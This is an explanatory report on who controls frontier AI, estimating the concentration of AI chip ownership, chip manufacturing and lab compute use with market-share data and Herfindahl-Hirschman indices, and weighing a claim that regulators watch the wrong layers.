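# Who Owns Frontier AI: Concentration of Compute, Training and Model Access, and Whether Public and Regulatory Understanding Keeps Up

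## The layers of control and how concentration is measured

Frontier AI models are those at or near the highest general capability at a given date. Only a few organisations, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train them, and the industry calls these organisations frontier labs. Training and running these models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, most of which belong to a partly different group of companies. The companies set the terms on which customers access the finished models, and since 2026 the US government has partly set them too.

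Who controls frontier AI depends on which stage one looks at between the chip factory and the user. Economists use measures of market concentration to describe how far a few firms dominate a stage, and competition authorities also use these measures when they review mergers.

### From chip to user

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the arithmetic that AI models run on. Prominent examples are Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. A single company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates how many AI chips exist and who has them, and it produces much of the public data on the subject.

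Each chip has a logic die that does the arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory that supplies the data, joined in a packaging step. The buyer also needs networking switches, ordinary processors, storage, cooling, a power supply, a building and land, none of which Epoch AI includes in its estimates of chip production costs. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre, including this equipment, typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips. Economists call firms that supply inputs such as chips "upstream" and firms that turn those inputs into products or services closer to the final customer "downstream".

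Compute is the processing capacity of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's compute belongs to the hyperscalers, the five largest data-centre owners: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. All except Meta rent chips to other companies through cloud businesses, and all except Oracle have sizeable AI labs of their own. Google and Meta also use a great deal of compute to rank advertisements and recommend content. Epoch AI considers it unclear whether cloud rental, in-house labs or products of this kind use the largest share.

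A lab needs compute first for experiments to find out which methods work, then for training, which produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well, and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. The final training run does not always use the most compute. Most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

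Training produces numbers called weights, and anyone who has a model's weights can run it on suitable chips. A lab can keep the weights private, which makes the model closed, or publish them, which makes it open-weight. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the publisher has no practical way to recall it. The strongest models are closed, though their lead is not large. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best open-weight models trailed them by about four months in the first half of 2026.

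Customers use a closed model through an app or an API, an interface that sends their requests to a model on someone else's machines and returns the answers. Those machines may belong to the lab's cloud supplier, and the large cloud companies also host OpenAI and Anthropic models that customers reach through the cloud companies' own APIs. In a restricted release, a lab offers a model only to users it selects, rather than to anyone who pays.

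### Four separate powers

Owning chips, using them, holding a model's weights and deciding who may use the model are separate powers, and a company can have some without the others. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models, keeps their weights and sets the terms of use, but it owns very little of the hardware. It rents most of what it needs, mainly from Amazon and from Google, which trains competing models.

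In May 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Claude as well. According to SpaceX's filing for a share offering, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Either party can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so a competitor could withdraw part of Anthropic's compute. Anthropic's control over access to its models is also limited, because the government can shut them off, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*.

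Oracle is nearly the reverse. It owns enough chips to count as a hyperscaler and rents most of them out, with OpenAI as a major customer, but it has no frontier model of its own.

Any statistic on who holds compute needs a rule for whether to credit a chip to its owner or its user. Epoch AI's main dataset covers ownership, so chips that a lab rents count towards the cloud company. A second Epoch AI dataset covers use. The same chip can appear in both under different companies' names, and adding a hyperscaler's share from one to a lab's share from the other would count it twice.

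A company's share of compute can also fall while the amount it owns grows. Suppose a firm owns 20% of a world stock of 1 million chips and, a year later, 15% of a stock of 3 million. Its holding has grown from 200,000 chips to 450,000. Growth on that scale is realistic, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Neither share nor amount measures capability, because a company can use the same chips for a frontier model or for choosing advertisements.

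### Counting compute in H100-equivalents

AI chips differ widely in speed, so a plain count of them would mislead. Researchers convert each stock of chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Peak speed here means the maximum number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, where an 8-bit operation is a calculation on low-precision numbers of eight binary digits. For chips that cannot work at 8-bit precision, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit figure. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

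The unit's weakness is that chips rarely work at their peak. A chip running a model must keep fetching data from memory, and when the memory is too slow, the arithmetic circuits sit idle. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI itself calls operations an incomplete measure and points to memory bandwidth, the maximum rate at which data can move between a chip's memory and its compute units. Bandwidth matters most when a model handles long inputs or outputs. Large models also run across many chips at once, and the links between those chips can slow them down.

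The importance of the choice of measure became clearer in November 2026, when Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that, by this index, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Compute measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Changing the measure could also change companies' shares, since some companies' chips have faster memory than others'.

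Real performance, however, is harder to compare than peak speed. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that testing model performance alone is not enough to judge a chip, because developers usually optimise a model for particular hardware. Calculating H100e requires only a published specification and an estimate of the number of chips, which is probably why it remains the common unit. It is a fair guide to differences between owners only when those differences are large.

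### The concentration ratio and the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

The simplest measure of concentration is the concentration ratio, the combined share of the largest few firms. The three-firm ratio, for instance, adds up the three largest shares. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) takes in every firm. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Because the formula squares each firm's share, one large firm adds far more to the index than several small firms with the same combined share. Two hypothetical markets, each with five firms, show the effect.

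| Firm | Share in market A | Squared | Share in market B | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1,600 | 60% | 3,600 |
| 2 | 25% | 625 | 10% | 100 |
| 3 | 15% | 225 | 10% | 100 |
| 4 | 12% | 144 | 10% | 100 |
| 5 | 8% | 64 | 10% | 100 |
| Total | 100% | **HHI 2,658** | 100% | **HHI 4,000** |

The three-firm concentration ratio is 80% in both markets, although one firm dominates market B and none dominates market A. The HHI separates them.

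An HHI of 2,658 means little to most readers, so economists often convert the index into an equivalent number of equal-sized firms by dividing 10,000 by it. Market A is as concentrated as a market of 3.8 equal-sized firms, and market B as one of 2.5. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study that applies the HHI to every stage of AI supply from minerals to models, Akimitsu (2026) traces this reading to the economist Morris Adelman in 1969.

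Data on AI seldom cover every firm, and sources often group the smaller ones as "other". If a source gave firms 4 and 5 of market A only as a combined 20%, a reader could only place the index between 2,450 (assuming the 20% belongs to countless tiny firms) and 2,850 (assuming it belongs to one). Akimitsu uses the lower figure in such cases, so the resulting indices are minimum values.

US agencies treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. This threshold appears in the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines that the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023. It falls between the scores for markets of five equal firms (2,000) and six equal firms (1,667). The threshold is a convention. The agencies first set it at 1,800 in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. Andrew Ferguson, as FTC chairman,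 later confirmed that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect. *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reported that the commission was applying them to AI mergers.

Under the guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger may substantially lessen competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The companies can try to rebut the presumption. The rise equals twice the product of the two firms' shares, so a merger of firms 4 and 5 in market A would add 2 × 12 × 8 = 192 points and meet the test. The agencies apply the same presumption to a merger that adds more than 100 points and creates a firm with over 30% of the market. Neither presumption applies to a company that reaches that size by winning customers or buying more chips.

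### Where the market is drawn

How an analyst defines a market can determine how concentrated it looks. Syverson (2019) explains in *Macroeconomics and Market Power* that defining the market too broadly makes concentration look too low, and defining it too narrowly makes it look too high.

Competition authorities start by identifying substitutes, the products buyers would switch to if terms got worse. One common method is the hypothetical monopolist test, described in the Department of Justice's *Market Definition*. It asks whether a single firm controlling every product in a proposed market would profit from a small but significant price rise, often 5%. If too many buyers would switch to other products for the rise to be profitable, the proposed market is too narrow. For frontier models, the result would depend partly on how many customers would accept an open-weight model that is four months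 behind. Many might, though those who need the best available coding model might not. *Market Definition* acknowledges that "there can be many places to draw that line" between products inside and outside a market.

The analyst must also decide what to count. The Department of Justice's *Calculating Market Shares and Concentration* lists revenue, units sold, production capacity and number of users as possible bases, each suited to different markets. Shares of H100e measure capacity. User numbers are more informative when a product is free or nearly free, as many chatbots are.

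Akimitsu's concentration figures for AI models vary widely depending on what is counted and how developers are grouped. Counting the models each developer released in 2025 gives an HHI of about 490, equivalent to about 20 firms with equal shares. Usage in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to models from many companies, gives about 1,150. Grouping the developers by country gives an HHI above 5,500 for 2026.

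All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and two of them need careful interpretation. The figure for countries uses only 23 models from the first seven months of the year. The fuller data for 2025, when Chinese organisations released 48% of the models and American ones 41%, imply an index of about 4,000, still far above the threshold. The count by developer covers 164 models in a single year, many more than could plausibly be at the frontier, and gives a minor release the same weight as a model with hundreds of millions of users, so it is weak evidence that the frontier is open to many firms.

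Akimitsu argues that the boundary is less of a problem upstream, where a step such as printing the most advanced chips has no ready substitute. That seems right for the machines and materials, but less clearly so for the chips themselves, since a lab can move some of its work from Nvidia's chips to Google's or Amazon's.

### Share and power over price

Market power, in the textbook sense Syverson uses, is a firm's ability to influence the price at which it sells, and in practice to keep that price above the cost of producing one more unit. Concentration is at best indirect evidence of market power.

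Some theory does link the two. In the Cournot model, firms sell identical goods and compete by choosing how much to produce. The average profit margin, as a fraction of the price, equals the HHI divided by 10,000 and then by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 2, the average margin would be about 13% in market A and 20% in market B.

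In other economic models, concentration rises because competition has become fiercer. Syverson works through one in which firms sell differentiated products and have different production costs. When buyers find it easier to switch, they move to the lowest-cost producers, and the highest-cost ones close. The survivors have larger shares and thinner margins. Something similar could happen in AI if a lab won customers from its competitors with a better or cheaper model.

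Miller, Berry and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the misuse of regressions of price on the HHI* that a statistical link between price and concentration does not show that one causes the other, because both result from supply and demand conditions. They still hold that economic theory is consistent with the legal presumption against mergers that further concentrate an already concentrated market. A high HHI is therefore reasonable grounds for a closer look, but a finding of market power needs evidence on prices, costs and how easily customers can leave.

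Suppliers control delivery as well as price. Akimitsu points out that a rise in the price of an input affects the cost of the final product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a material accounts for 1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by about 1%. But if the supplier stops delivering and no substitute exists, the chip can't be made. Much of the power in AI is this power to cut off supply, including a cloud company's right to end a lease and a government's ability to shut off a model. A firm can be exposed to it even in a market with an HHI well below 1,800.

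## Who owns and who makes the chips

The five hyperscalers own a growing majority of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that their share, measured in H100e, rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the fourth quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts the growth of total capacity since 2022 at about 3.3 times a year, or roughly eightfold between those two dates. On these figures, the five companies' holdings grew about ninefold and everyone else's about sixfold.

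### The largest owners

Google owns the most AI compute by a wide margin. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that came from its own TPUs. The other four hyperscalers got most of their compute from Nvidia, although Amazon also has a large chip programme of its own.

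The figures for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle below come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which used Epoch AI's data. Each share is the company's holding divided by a world total of about 20 million H100e.

| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
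| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | about 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | about 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | about 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies together | just over 1 million | just over 5% |
| All others | about 3.3 million | about 17% |

CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. xAI develops the Grok models and now belongs to SpaceX.

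These shares give an HHI of about 1,260, equivalent to about eight equal owners. The index would rise to about 1,560 if one company held everything in the last row and another held all the Chinese chips. Both values are below the US threshold of 1,800, so ownership of compute is less concentrated than the 71% figure might suggest. The index is only a rough guide here because the owners use many of their chips themselves and never offer them on a market.

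Epoch AI also uses "ownership" loosely. It credits a chip to the technology company that controls it, even when outside investors own part of the data centre or lenders hold the chips as collateral. Investors co-own Colossus 2, one of xAI's two large sites near Memphis, and will co-own Meta's planned Hyperion site.

### From chip sales to owners

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell or buy, so Epoch AI infers the numbers, beginning with each chip designer's total sales. For Nvidia and AMD, it divides the revenue they report to investors among chip types, then uses average prices to convert each share into a number of chips.

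Epoch AI assigns all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese companies as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company has many customers, often sells to them through server manufacturers and does not publish a list of who bought what.

Nvidia tells investors how much it depends on its largest customers. For most of 2025, it attributed about 50% of its data-centre revenue to "large cloud service providers". Epoch AI takes this to mean the hyperscalers other than Meta. With Meta included, the share would be nearer 60%. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia said that its top five customers accounted for slightly over 50%.

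Analysts' estimates help divide that total among companies. Bloomberg analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's revenue through January 2025 to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Data-centre products brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so Epoch AI scales these percentages up slightly and estimates Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue at about 21%. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, more than twice as many as any other hyperscaler.

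Epoch AI then checked these shares against each company's capital spending. Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before, even though AI was driving that spending up. Epoch AI considered this implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

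Hyperscalers also pay less per chip than other buyers do, so their share of the chips is slightly larger than their share of the revenue. If *h* is their share of the market and *d* is their discount, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the average buyer, is:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50% and *d* at 10%, the result is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Epoch AI puts the discount at 5–10% and raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3–6%.

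Epoch AI estimates how many chips xAI and CoreWeave have from their data centres instead of from sales. CoreWeave disclosed 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. After that it published only its power capacity, so Epoch AI converts each new megawatt into chips using the power each chip type draws. The estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

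The "Other" category covers the rest, roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this category.

### How far the headline could be wrong

Epoch AI's corrections give an idea of the likely errors in its estimates. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other", which inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e, or 5%. In an earlier version of its headline, Epoch AI put the five companies' share of the total at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Removing 1 million H100e from the total raises a share of 68% to 71%, so the double count probably explains most of the difference between the earlier and current shares.

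Errors in the estimates of the hyperscalers' own chips have less effect on the five companies' combined share, because they change both the companies' holdings and the world total. Epoch AI estimates Google's TPUs at 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e. Across that range, Google's share would vary from about 22% to 27%, but the combined share would stay between 70% and 72%.

Such errors can still distort the figure for one company. In March 2026 Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after switching to volumes that Amazon disclosed. The change removed about 0.7 million H100e, a large amount for a company with about 2.5 million H100e in total.

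The estimate that five companies own 71% of the world's compute depends most on how Nvidia's sales are divided among buyers. Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of that compute, and Epoch AI assigns about 60% of them to the hyperscalers. If the true figure were 50%, the five companies' share would fall to about 65%, still a clear majority.

The eight-point rise since early 2024 is less certain than the majority itself. The starting figure of 63% depends on purchases in 2022 and 2023, which Epoch AI divided up partly by extrapolating from later estimates. Evidence on Oracle's early purchases is especially limited.

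Epoch AI also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and including them would raise the five companies' share a little. It counts a chip when the supplier books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on. Roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that about 16 million of them were operating.

### Signs from 2026

The 71% figure is for the end of 2025. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because its data were not yet final, and other evidence from that year is mixed.

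Customers other than the hyperscalers led the growth in Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter ending in January. Anthropic has also started to buy chips of its own, ordering $21 billion of Google's newest TPUs from Broadcom, which helps Google design and supply them. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of one gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about 600,000 chips. Their computing power would equal that of about 1.4 million Nvidia H100s, more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025.

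However, the hyperscalers are still buying heavily. *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) puts Google's commitments alone at $811 billion. These are promises to buy, so they are better evidence of the companies' intentions than of what they own.

### National shares

The seven companies in the table are all American and together own about 78% of the world's compute. Chinese companies own just over 5%, and Epoch AI found that their share had fallen over time. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses the same Epoch AI data but gives China 11.5%.

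The two figures use different units. Epoch AI's 5% measures peak speed, and the 11.5% measures electrical power in gigawatts. Chinese companies own many chips that need more power for the same amount of computing, as Epoch AI's data on individual chips show:

| Chip | Power per chip | Speed in H100e | Power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (made for China) | 400 W | 0.15 | about 2,700 W |
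| Huawei Ascend 910B | 400 W | 0.35 | about 1,100 W |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 1 | 700 W |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,200 W | about 2.5 | about 480 W |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export controls, which restrict the sale of faster chips to China. A data centre full of H20s would need more than five times as much power as one full of B200s to reach the same peak speed. *Compute Forecast* uses gigawatts to help governments plan electricity supply. H100e is the better unit for comparing how much AI work each country could do, despite its weaknesses.

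Neither figure includes smuggled chips or the American chips that some Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips reached mainland China illegally in 2024 and 2025. Its median estimate for the Nvidia compute that Chinese customers have bought legally since 2022 is 400,000 H100e. Adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share of world compute to between 7% and 13%.

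The share of the world's compute that a country owns can differ from the share located there, because American companies build data centres abroad. *Compute Forecast* puts the share located in Europe at roughly 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres were in China in July 2026, counting sites still under construction. The roughly 60 sites represented about 27% of the world's deployed compute, so they are limited evidence of where the rest is.

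### Public and academic owners

Governments and universities once owned a much larger share of the most powerful AI machines. Among the AI supercomputers that researchers could document, companies' share of total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% by early 2025. Both percentages are approximate because these machines made up only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, and some companies report their systems more fully than others.

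Epoch AI's more recent data do not list public owners separately. Public owners outside China are part of the 17% in the last row of the ownership table, along with neoclouds, carmakers and every other company that buys its own chips. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia compute in this group. If so, public bodies and universities outside China and the remaining companies together own less than about 9% of the world's compute. Those companies include Tesla, which alone reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025.

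AMD designed the MI300A mainly for scientific computing, and its users include US national laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that the MI300As AMD sold in the first three quarters of 2024 were equivalent in combined speed to about 57,000 H100s. Nvidia sold almost 2 million H100s and H200s in the same period.

Government support does not necessarily lead to government ownership. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that build computing capacity for a country other than the United States, usually with backing from that country's government. These projects brought in about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, but according to Epoch AI, companies seem to own most of them.

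### Nvidia's share of the market

Even fewer companies make the chips than own them. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100 equivalents (H100e) from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei. Nvidia accounts for 65.5% of this total. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, is about 4,800, roughly what it would be if two firms split the market equally.

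Akimitsu gives no HHI for accelerators but reports that one firm supplies about 86% of them. That share alone would put the HHI at 7,400 or more. The 65.5% and 86% figures probably differ because the sources treat chips that companies make for themselves differently, or because one measures revenue and the other speed. Without Google's and Amazon's chips, Nvidia's share of Voronoi's total would be 89% and the HHI about 8,000.

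The right market boundary depends on the buyer. The wider market makes sense for a lab, which can rent TPUs or Trainium chips instead of Nvidia's. A neocloud that wanted to buy chips and rent them out could not buy TPUs while Google kept them all, so it was left mainly with Nvidia and AMD. Broadcom's sales to Anthropic have started to blur that distinction. Nvidia is very strong under either definition.

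Nvidia's largest customers have bargaining power too. Five companies account for more than half of its data-centre revenue, and two of them, Google and Amazon, make competing chips in large numbers. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia supports neoclouds, including by investing in them, to stop a few powerful buyers from dominating the market. Nvidia therefore has a reason to keep chip ownership spread out.

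### The suppliers behind the chips

Nvidia designs its chips but relies on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes almost all AI chips, to manufacture them. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging. It depends on the Dutch company ASML for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns.

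Akimitsu compares these stages on a single scale. The accelerator row combines the two estimates of Nvidia's share given above, and the other rows are Akimitsu's.

| Stage | Largest suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | top three, 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | top three, 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia, 65.5–86% | about 4,800–7,400 |
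| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Gallium, used in chips | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make all the high-bandwidth memory. A concentration index of 4,174 with a leader at 57% implies that the other two have about 21.5% each. The index for packaging is just the square of TSMC's 90% share, because Akimitsu leaves out smaller competitors.

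Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than logic dies, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. Even well-funded buyers had to wait for a handful of suppliers to expand.

### Does public debate watch the wrong layers?

Akimitsu's central claim is that concentration is lowest in models and cloud services, which get the most public and regulatory attention, and rises upstream, where there is little attention. The measurements support the part about concentration fairly well, but support for the part about attention is much weaker.

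Akimitsu's evidence consists of citations to academic work on AI models, a 2023 review by the UK's competition authority and a 2025 FTC report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. It does not include counts of news stories, speeches, hearings or investigations. The same literature review also cites several studies of concentration in the chip supply chain. Governments have paid attention to that supply chain too. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and China began requiring export licenses for gallium in 2023. A narrower claim is plausible, that competition authorities have paid more attention to models and cloud services than to packaging or lithography.

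Akimitsu defends the market boundaries by arguing that the upstream steps have no ready substitutes, which is convincing for EUV lithography. Including Nikon and Canon, which sell older types of lithography machine, would lower the index, but a manufacturer of the most advanced chips could not simply switch to those machines.

The cloud market, by contrast, is defined very broadly. It covers companies that rent servers for websites and ordinary business software as well as labs that need tens of thousands of linked AI chips. Those labs have far fewer suppliers to choose from. The broad definition lowers the cloud figure, which is at the downstream end, and so makes the difference between upstream and downstream look larger. Akimitsu acknowledges that the figure is low for this reason, but says the study therefore understates the difference.

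The cloud figure is also out of date. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* puts the top three companies' share at 67%, four points higher than Akimitsu's figure. Both use data from Synergy Research Group. The newer share implies an index of at least 1,500. The index would come near those for packaging and lithography only if the cloud market were defined much more narrowly or consolidated much further, so the broad pattern still holds.

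Comparisons with minerals are less reliable because Akimitsu counts minerals by country rather than by company. China's 99% of gallium production could come from one company or from many. Counting by country makes sense when the danger is an export ban, which a government can impose on all its companies at once. But American companies own at least 78% of the world's compute, so counting by country would also raise the index for compute ownership from about 1,260 to more than 6,000.

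Akimitsu also concludes that antitrust law largely cannot reach the most concentrated layers, because they are under foreign or state control. From an American point of view, this is true of TSMC, ASML and Chinese gallium producers, but not of Nvidia, an American company with a larger share of its market than any cloud company has of the cloud market.

A separate index for each stage can also fail to capture a company's power across several stages. TSMC already makes the logic dies and packages them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a report by The Information that TSMC is considering making advanced memory as well, at Nvidia's request, during a severe shortage. TSMC's entry would probably lower the index for memory, but the industry would then depend on TSMC for one more part of the chip.

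## Which labs use the compute

OpenAI probably used more AI compute than any other lab at the end of 2025, with Google DeepMind close behind. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much compute five labs used for research, training and inference. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get most of theirs from parent companies that also need chips for other work. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, mainly uses data centres that SpaceX owns.

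The last column divides each estimate by the roughly 16 million H100e that were operating worldwide.

| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range | Share of the five labs' total | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% | 7% |
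| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 100% | 38% |

OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is well within the margin of error. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and likely that SpaceXAI was fifth.

### From gigawatts to H100-equivalents

Of the five, only OpenAI has published its compute capacity over several years. Its figures, given as electrical power, are 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for the end of 2023, 0.6 GW for the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert such figures to H100e.

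Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI's power figure covers only the peak draw of the computing equipment. If the figure also includes cooling and other building systems, less of that power is left for chips. Allowing for this possibility, for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's own count, Epoch AI arrives at a median estimate of 1.95 GW for the end of 2025.

Epoch AI then divides the power among types of chip. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes each year's new capacity has the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales about three months earlier. An installed H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the power used by the server and related equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but is 2.53 times as fast. One megawatt therefore supports computing power equal to about 690 H100s if the chips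 are H100s, or about 1,210 if they are GB200s.

OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in two years, from about 103,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Its compute roughly quadrupled each year while its power tripled, because the newer chips do more work per watt. In 2025 OpenAI added 1.3 GW of power, enough to run about 0.9 million H100e if every new chip were an H100, or about 1.6 million if every one were a GB200. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI added about 1.36 million H100e that year, which is between those two figures.

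Spending offers a second route to the same quantity:

H100e = annual spending rate ÷ (price of one H100e for an hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI used this method for Anthropic at the end of 2024, when no power figure was available. It estimated that Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and paying about $1.95 per H100e-hour, which gives 209,000 H100e. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, spending implies 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The two estimates for 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because a year's total spending does not show how fast the company was spending in December.

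### Weaker evidence for the other labs

The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making a competitor look small. The memo also fits poorly with reported spending. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but 1.4 GW is nearly 75% of OpenAI's 1.9 GW. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, is better evidence for the estimate. It held about 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic rented many other chips as well, so a total above 1 million H100e is plausible.

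DeepMind's compute is hard to estimate because it shares Google's chips with other users. Epoch AI estimates that about 3.4 million of the 5 million H100e that Google owned were operating. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outsiders but also runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the whole, and acknowledges that the first two percentages involve significant guesswork. Its estimate that Meta's lab used about half of Meta's operating chips is similarly rough.

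SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX has disclosed the number of chips at its two Colossus sites. The documentation gives a median of 635,000 H100e, slightly higher than the median in the September announcement.

Epoch AI also counts compute differently for OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic pays for the compute that cloud companies use to run its models on their own APIs, so Epoch AI counts it as Anthropic's. OpenAI did not pay for the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models this way, so Epoch AI leaves it out. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, to about 2.2 million H100e, and make its lead much clearer.

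### Two concentration indices

The HHI for these labs depends on whether the rest of the world's compute belongs in the calculation. Among the five labs alone, it is:

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200

With each lab's share of the 16 million H100e operating worldwide, the same sum is:

10.9² + 9.9² + 7.4² + 6.2² + 3.8² ≈ 325

The index of 2,200 is close to 2,000, the minimum for five firms, which they would score if all were equal. The leading labs were therefore fairly evenly matched at the end of 2025. None had a commanding lead in compute, and even if DeepMind's true figure were at the top of its range, the index would be only about 2,450. The index exceeds the US threshold of 1,800, but so would the index for any five firms.

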